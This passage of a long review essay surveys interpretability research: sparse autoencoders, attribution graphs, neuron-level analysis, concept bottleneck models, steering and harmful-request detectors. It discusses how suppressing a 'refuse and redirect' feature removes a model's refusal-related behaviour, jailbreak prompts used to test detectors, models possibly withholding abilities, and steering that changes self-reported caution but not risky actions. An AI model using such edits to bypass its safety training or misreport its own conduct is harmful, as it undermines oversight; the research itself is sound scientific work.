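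The leading explanation was superposition, in which each concept is represented by a combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs and could make no sense of it. Because 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, this code can represent far more concepts than one that uses a separate neuron for each. But a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat beside a loaf of bread, so the code works only if few concepts are present at once.

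Real activations are graded, so in the usual version of the hypothesis each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly. If networks store concepts this way, it is close to arbitrary which concepts share a neuron, and researchers have to find the directions before they can study anything else.

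### Sparse autoencoder features and their defects

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find those directions. An SAE can have many times more features than the network has neurons, so "cat" and "chair" can each have their own feature. In encouraging early results, researchers found recognisable features, including one for God, even in a language model with 512 neurons.

However, the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the Anthropic study of that small model, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

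Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that splitting can also damage the general feature. They found a feature that was active on words starting with S, but not on the word "short", which had its own feature. SAE training penalises having many features active at once. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short" and leaving the general one inactive. The general feature then has exceptions that are missing from its description. In a lending model, a feature for "high-risk postcode" could be inactive on a postcode that has its own feature, and an auditor who relied on the general feature would miss that postcode.

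There also seems to be no correct dictionary to aim for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, but that their features are not basic units either. A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first one's features, split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Two auditors who each train an SAE on the same model could therefore get largely different lists of features.

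*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the further possibility that, even if a network's whole computation could be broken into basic features, many of them would not match any concept that people have.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt.

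To make a graph, the researchers replace part of the model with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active features. They add error terms to correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt and keep the model's attention as it was. With both fixed, the effects of the active features add together, so the researchers can assign each connection a number. They then discard the connections that contribute little to the answer and group similar features by hand.

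In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker route ran directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model worked out the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

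Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even these describe only part of the computation. The graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, and the error terms have no interpretation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already pointed out that errors are a bigger problem for circuits than for single features. Inserting an SAE at even one layer makes a language model much worse, and studying a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers at once.

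An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The Dallas graph does not show how the model would answer a question about Chicago, or rule out that the model sometimes uses another method. This limit was partly deliberate. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid a problem with reading the weights directly.

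### Reading a model from its weights

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so someone who could read them as a programmer reads code could explain the whole model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested how far this is possible with a one-layer transformer that had 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its weight matrices together to get "virtual weights". Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another, where the units are tokens, their positions in the text, and the features of a transcoder.

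One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Someone reading the weights would find a strong rule, even though learning it would not have improved the model's predictions.

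Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. The model has to pass information about all 4,096 tokens through 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap, and training cannot set each connection separately. The example is particularly convincing because the units at both ends are tokens, so the misleading connection cannot be the result of an SAE finding the wrong features.

They gave each virtual weight two scores. Helpfulness is how much worse the model predicts when the weight is removed. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output, for better or worse, and for weights that lead directly to the output they estimate it as

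$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, $p$ gives the model's probabilities for those tokens, and the average is over the training text. A large push towards a token that the model considers almost impossible hardly counts. This is why "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place.

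Across the whole model, the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error), compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But tens of millions of the 331 million virtual weights remained. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the 331 million, or about eight million connections, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the original model.

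Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is their choice of units, and that a description of the model in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech might need far fewer connections. That may be right, but nobody has found such units yet, even for a one-layer model, so for now an auditor can't understand a large language model by reading its weights.

### The case for returning to neurons

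Meanwhile, evidence accumulated that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than neurons at locating variables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, which removed one of the main practical reasons for preferring SAEs.

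Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broader case in October 2026. He helped discover the supposed examples of superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks he misread them. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. In another famous example, a car feature spread into several dog neurons, apparently to be recovered later. Cammarata says no later part of the network reads that combination.

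He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which what a neuron detects expands in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" seems arbitrary only if the intermediate step is missing.

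Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation, which can be positive or negative, and adds the result to the model's main channel, so a negative activation subtracts what a positive one adds. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges each separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

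In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the Gospel of John. On both, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

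Shone and Dunlap examined two other objections to neurons. One is that the meaning of a neuron's output might change from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

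Neurons would have a considerable advantage for auditing. Two auditors with the same model weights examine the same neurons, but the SAEs they train may differ because of random initialization. The auditors may still disagree about what a neuron does, but they can check each other's work without first agreeing on which SAE to use.

### What the 90% estimate depends on

Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate depends on where he sets the thresholds. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, while its weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. An auditor who ignores everything below half the maximum will find that the neuron responds to one subject, but lowering the cutoff to a twentieth of the maximum raises the count to three, and someone then has to decide whether these are related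 enough to count as one.

There is no standard way to decide whether a neuron has one job or several. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates one neuron's activations into a group about causes and a group about prepositions. A linguist might see a connection, since English often uses prepositions to express causes, while another reader might count two jobs. The answer also depends on the tool. Cammarata's tool used only the preceding text, so it gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated" jobs that turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". When he looked closely at strong activations in small samples, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though that is an easier standard to meet than having one job.

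Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron with one role when its activation is positive and an unrelated role when it is negative counts as two successes. If 90% of poles had a single role and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have a single role at each pole.

Cammarata attaches little importance to the exact number, and says he included it because early readers wanted one. Why things share a neuron probably matters more than the number to a scientist, but it may not to someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector. The V shape helps explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, but the neuron would still pick out cars when someone used it to find cats.

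Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the case for ignoring weak activations in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from random text. A more impressive result is that the descriptions could be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

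### Objections to the return

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A reader has to deal with the number, not the share.

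The 92.2% figure also leaves out a group of neurons that the model uses for every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not alter. According to inneratom-ai, with these included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule rather than 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The model is still fairly sparse after these corrections, which do not test whether each neuron has only one job. inneratom-ai plans to examine that next.

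A 2.9% rise may also be more serious than it sounds. Bushnaq warned that discarding most of what a model has learned may raise average loss only slightly, because much of a model's knowledge matters on only a few tokens. He was writing about SAEs, but the same is true of zeroing weak activations.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on. People want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may not help where it is most needed. The post suggests testing on nonsense, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. It also proposes a good minimum standard: we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an interpretation than from reading the prompt.

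Several established researchers quoted in Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report were less enthusiastic about the essay than its many admirers. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

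Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because knowing that most neurons have one job may not be enough to follow a long computation. The interference weights support this, since even connections between perfectly clear units were misleading in that model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the main channel between layers, where saving space matters much more, but not in the neurons. That would fit both sets of results, because Cammarata would be right about the units while the connections between them remained hard to read.

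### Completeness against readability

The evidence now favours trying neurons before SAE features when tracing how a model produces one answer, since neurons need no extra training and seem to work about as well. Both are too fine-grained for finding out what happened in a long conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of SAE feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

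The same update describes an attempt to use coarser units. Researchers averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one turn, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what a reader would want to know.

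When a language model compared averaged and ordinary features as descriptions of a turn, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The averaged features summarized each turn better but lost the details that distinguished it from other turns. A feature strongly active on only one token in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its strength to the average, so a single suspicious step in a long turn could easily disappear from the average.

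Written descriptions have a similar weakness. Those from natural language autoencoders were right about general themes more often than about names and quotations, and generating them for every token of a long conversation takes too much compute. They are still good first guesses, which researchers can check with finer units. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check a description of how Claude had done a sum.

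This combination works well for explaining behaviour that someone has already noticed. It is less reliable for an auditor who wants to rule something out, because the auditor uses the coarse description to decide where to look more closely. If the description omits a rare exception, the auditor won't examine the neurons that would have revealed it.

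## Experiments that change a model through its interpretation

Interchange interventions test faithfulness by changing a step in a model's computation and checking whether the output matches a prediction. Such a change can also be useful beyond testing, because a developer who can predict its effect has some control over the model.

Studies of these changes often mix up three standards of success. The weakest is that the predicted change occurs. A stricter standard is that nothing else changes, and a third, separate standard is that no simpler method works as well. Suppose a bank suppresses a "postcode" feature in its lending model, and the model then approves an applicant it had refused. The bank still has to check that the model hasn't started approving people who cannot repay. If deleting the postcode from the application form would have had the same effect, the bank did not need to look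 inside the network.

### Models with a readable step

The easiest place to try this is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-named concepts from the input and then the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ turns it into a list of concept values, and $f$ turns those values into the answer $\hat{y}$. Since $f$ receives only the concept values, anyone can change one, run $f$ again and see exactly how the answer changes.

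For example, a lending model of this kind might add 2 points for a stable income, subtract 3 for a recent default, and approve anyone who scores zero or more. It predicts that an applicant has both, gives her −1 and refuses the loan. A loan officer notices that the default was eight years ago and changes "recent default" from 1 to 0. The applicant's score becomes 2, and the model approves the loan.

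The idea is old and fell out of favour when ordinary neural networks became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it by resizing one layer of a modern network to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. One task was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The concept models' typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

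When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They always replaced the same two, so nobody had to notice which predictions were wrong. No doctor took part in this experiment. The true values came from the dataset's labels, most of them by a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues say that it would take careful studies with people to show that a radiologist and a model do better together.

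They also used linear probes to read the same concepts from the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept models. Even with an accurate probe, they would not have known how to change one concept in the ordinary network without disturbing others. The concept models therefore had an advantage over probing a network after training.

A correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself. A model might grade arthritis partly by swelling, and correcting its estimate of the swelling could make the grade more accurate, though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis. The loan officer's correction likewise shows how the lending model works, but not what would make the applicant more likely to repay.

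### Information that leaks through the concepts

In one version of the X-ray model, supplying the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had trained both halves of this model together to minimise

$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With $\lambda = 0.01$, training rewarded accurate grades far more than accurate concepts, and the concept neurons drifted away from their labels.

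Leakage is one way this can happen. The concepts are supposed to be yes-or-no facts, but the neurons output graded numbers, which can carry extra information. The lending model's first half might output 0.91 for "stable income" when the applicant lives in one postcode and 0.95 when she lives in another, and its second half might learn to treat the two numbers differently. The model would then use postcode even though it is not on the list of concepts. A loan officer who replaced either number with 1 would erase the hidden signal along with the error, and the decision could change for an unintended reason. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists leakage as a problem for models that use graded concepts and train both halves together.

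Training $f$ separately from $g$, on true concept values, helps because $f$ then can't learn a private code from $g$. On the X-rays, the models trained this way had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, though they did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. A hospital would therefore have to decide before training whether doctors would correct the model's concepts.

A more basic worry is that the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used methods for explaining trained models to find which parts of an image each concept depended on, and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. I give this less weight than the failed corrections, because such methods can themselves mislead. But it is easy to see how the bird models could have this problem. Koh and colleagues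 gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a network could learn to recognise the species and give the wing colour assigned to it without examining the wing.

Labelling concepts is expensive, and some newer models avoid it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes one method in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplies the labels. The accuracy of the labels depends on CLIP, which may not detect what is in a particular picture.

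Language models are harder to build this way, because no list of concepts covers everything a writer might need. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel, a route from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. They warned that it would interfere with corrections, since it might carry its own version of a concept that someone had changed. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless used a bypass for text generation. They placed ordinary units beside the named concept units, and trained the ordinary units so that a classifier could not recover the concepts from them. This should reduce the interference, although the rest of the network might still be able to use a concept that the classifier can't find.

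### A refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most models have no readable step, so researchers have to find one. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a small study of what they call harm pressure. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When each question came after a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model got 62 right (48.1%).

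The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, or it might have identified the right one and switched at the last moment. To find out which, the researchers looked at a feature that normally marks correct answers. Under harm pressure, the feature was weaker overall but still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. So the model seemed to be withholding an answer it could still identify as correct.

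An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position in the text, with a key computed at each earlier position, and takes more information from positions where the two match well. Some heads normally pick out the correct answer and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads gave similar attention to both answers, and often slightly more to the wrong one. The interference had therefore already happened in the attention heads, which ruled out a last-minute switch between answers.

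The interference seemed to come from a feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side, it interacted with key-side features for harmful phrases to reduce attention. At a typical head, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

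Confused attention also explains the original fall to 48.1% better than a strategy of hiding answers does. With two options, guessing would score about 50%, whereas a model that deliberately and reliably hid the right answer would score close to zero. The model might still have withheld answers only on the questions it judged most dangerous.

If harm features on the correct answer drive attention away from it, suppressing them there should raise accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They also found that parts of the activations their features do not capture interact with the refusal feature, so their account is incomplete. They ask readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

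The study convincingly meets the weakest standard, since the predicted change occurred in almost every case. However, the researchers did not test for side effects. The feature is active across many kinds of refusal, so suppressing it probably affects more than multiple-choice questions and might also make the model help with fraud. They also did not compare suppressing the feature with a simpler method, such as adding a sentence that says the user's intentions are harmless or steering with the average difference between prompts with and without the threat. They apparently chose the feature and tested it on the same 129 questions, so new questions would be a fairer test.

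None of this matters much if the aim is to explain the behaviour, and nobody would want to release a model with this edit, because it makes the model more helpful to people who say they mean harm. The experiment did give the researchers something to follow up. They looked for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same way and found one for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model tends to send to a doctor. They also found that the base model, before its training as an assistant, answers all 129 questions correctly under harm pressure. The mechanism, or at least its use here, therefore comes from later training, so a developer should look for the cause there.

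### Side effects and the meaning of a direction

Side effects are common when researchers look for them. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic reported that features apparently related to gender bias could also change age bias considerably. Another feature, related to neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions without necessarily harming the abilities tested. Someone who measured only gender bias would see both results as successes.

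Part of the problem is that researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. Two features can be active on the same prompts but connect to different later features, so that only one of them affects the answer. A May 2026 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests also listing the later features that each feature influences most in ordinary use. This helps researchers tell similar features apart before steering with them.

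A steering vector that works may still not have a fixed meaning, though people usually assume that adding it more strongly produces more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers ordinary language models towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

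Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they do not show that directions found in the usual ways behave as strangely, and he agrees that steering by addition often works well. But someone who tested the first vector at only one strength would have given it a name that was wrong at the other three. Testing several strengths and combinations before naming a direction is a sensible precaution.

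Researchers also have to choose where to measure the effect of an intervention. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of finding a steering vector in four open models, which were steered while they either filled in a questionnaire about taking risks or performed a task that involved risk. It found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about its risk-taking and what it does. A developer who steered a model towards caution and then asked it how cautious it was could therefore easily be misled, because the model might report more caution while taking as many risks as before.

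### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Interpretability has struggled most in comparisons with simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two small Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers used text containing the concept, written by a language model, and text without it. They tested whether each method could detect the concept in new text, and whether it could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

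A second language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($u$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{u}}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. If a model responds to a request for a recipe with fluent praise of the Golden Gate Bridge and no recipe, it gets nothing. Detection scores are the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages over both models were:

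| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
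| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was the best method for steering, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. SAE features chosen by their descriptions did badly at both detecting concepts and steering. Choosing them with labelled examples made them much better detectors but slightly worse at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Finding where a model represents a concept is evidently a different problem from finding how to change what the model does with it.

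Stronger steering increased the intended effect but made every method worse at following instructions. The scores were low largely because of this trade-off.

The detection test was rather easy, since counting words did nearly as well as the best methods. The steering test was in some ways hard on SAEs, because the feature descriptions came from an automated system that tends to pick out particular words and miss abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions account for at least part of the result. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure in *Steering LLMs?*, the features came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This is a substantial improvement, but LoRA did much worse than prompting in the original results. Supervision also removes one of the attractions of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples.

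Prompting is not always reliable. Someone who suspects that a model is withholding an ability may not want to rely on asking it, and a user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its developer's instructions. A fair test of steering would concentrate on such cases, but AxBench mostly tests whether a method can make a model mention something, which is easy to do with a prompt.

### Detecting harmful requests

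Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a practical task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage, detecting prompts from users who wanted to do harm. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on nearly 4,000 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. A linear probe uses the whole activation and might pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a detector that uses only a few meaningful features would be less likely to do so.

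The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same 0-to-1 scale that AxBench uses for detection. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did slightly worse on an SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests that the SAEs lose some of the relevant information.

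SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the team's data. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A detector could therefore have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data, which also made the linear probe more reliable. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study of many datasets, found that simple methods could identify such problems about as well. It also found that adding SAE features to a set of ordinary detectors did not consistently improve them.

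After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that used the full activations, because "harmful intent" might depend on many concepts at once. He also pointed out that a probe used only to classify prompts, without anyone examining its direction, is hardly an interpretability method. He thought that when such a probe does better, people should become less confident that the task needs interpretability at all, as well as less confident in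 SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a gap this large meant the SAEs had failed to find a concept that people care about.

Both points seem right to me, and they concern different questions. The experiment shows that the probe is the better choice for a company that has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful requests. It provides much less evidence about whether SAE features correspond to real parts of the computation.

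Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody can collect data that separates the wanted behaviour from the unwanted. Suppose a system learns to identify people's professions from their biographies, and all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. No amount of this data shows whether the system uses profession or gender. Someone who can read its features can remove those about gender without more labels. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. He takes this as a sign that the test was too easy, not that the idea was wrong. That is fair, but the idea still needs to be tested on a harder case where deleting words fails.

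### Using neurons without extra training

A model's own neurons might be useful where labels are missing, because using them requires neither labels nor a trained dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model itself activates in certain contexts. They choose neurons by what activates each one and what it adds to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.

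Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. That makes them a reasonable first choice for someone who has a description of a problem and no data. But language models can now write labelled examples very cheaply. The 144 training examples that Wu and colleagues used for each concept cost less than a cent in total. Neurons therefore have the greatest advantage for behaviour that a language model can't easily imitate on request, which is also where it is hardest to check that the neurons work.

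Matching trained steering methods is also a modest achievement if prompting beats most of them, as it did on AxBench. A developer would still need to try a prompt first.

Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron from a model, then had a language model predict the neuron's activation on each token from a written description of the neuron. On text where the neuron was strongly active, putting these predictions in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test is demanding because a vague description such as "place names" would give the wrong values on most tokens. The remaining 27% roughly measures what the description leaves out, and the test does not cover the neuron's weak activations.

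### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Causal tracing is meant to find where a model stores a fact, which seems a natural first step toward changing it. The researcher gives the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to hold the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that facts are stored mainly in the middle layers, and developed a way to rewrite facts by editing weights there.

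Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose which layer to edit. They edited the same facts in different layers of a language model and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better for editing than others, but these were mostly the same layers regardless of the tracing results, and editing often worked well in a layer where the fact did not seem to be stored. They also tried several other versions of the editing problem and found a relationship in only one, where it was weak.

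Causal tracing measures which activations are enough to restore an answer, while an edit only has to make the model output a different one. A layer that plays no special part in recalling "Seattle" can still add enough support for "Paris" to outweigh it. The edit may therefore succeed without changing the original fact, so its success is weak evidence about where that fact was stored. The result also doesn't show that causal tracing is unfaithful, because tracing may correctly identify the activations that restore an answer even if editing doesn't require knowing them.

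Shone and Dunlap found in the first part of their study that models recall facts by several paths at once, so looking for a single location may have been a mistake.

Sometimes a better interpretation of an edit does lead to a better edit. In a widely read blog post in 2026, researchers described how GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed its weights directly. They presented this as a new way to program networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit was a form of steering:

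$$h \rightarrow h + (s \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a fixed direction that separates repetitive text from ordinary text, and $s$ determines how strongly each activation $h$ moves along it. Because the change is linear in $h$, it can be built into the weights. The small model had failed at mathematics partly because it got stuck repeating itself, and the edit discouraged the repetition.

After recognising the edit as steering, Wang and colleagues kept $v$ and trained $s$, which made the edit more effective. They also found that short artificial examples of repetition had given Astra a better direction than the small model's real answers would have. This example goes further than most because it has a baseline, the original edit, and the interpretation led to something that beat it. The interpretation explains a simple edit, though, not how the small model does mathematics.

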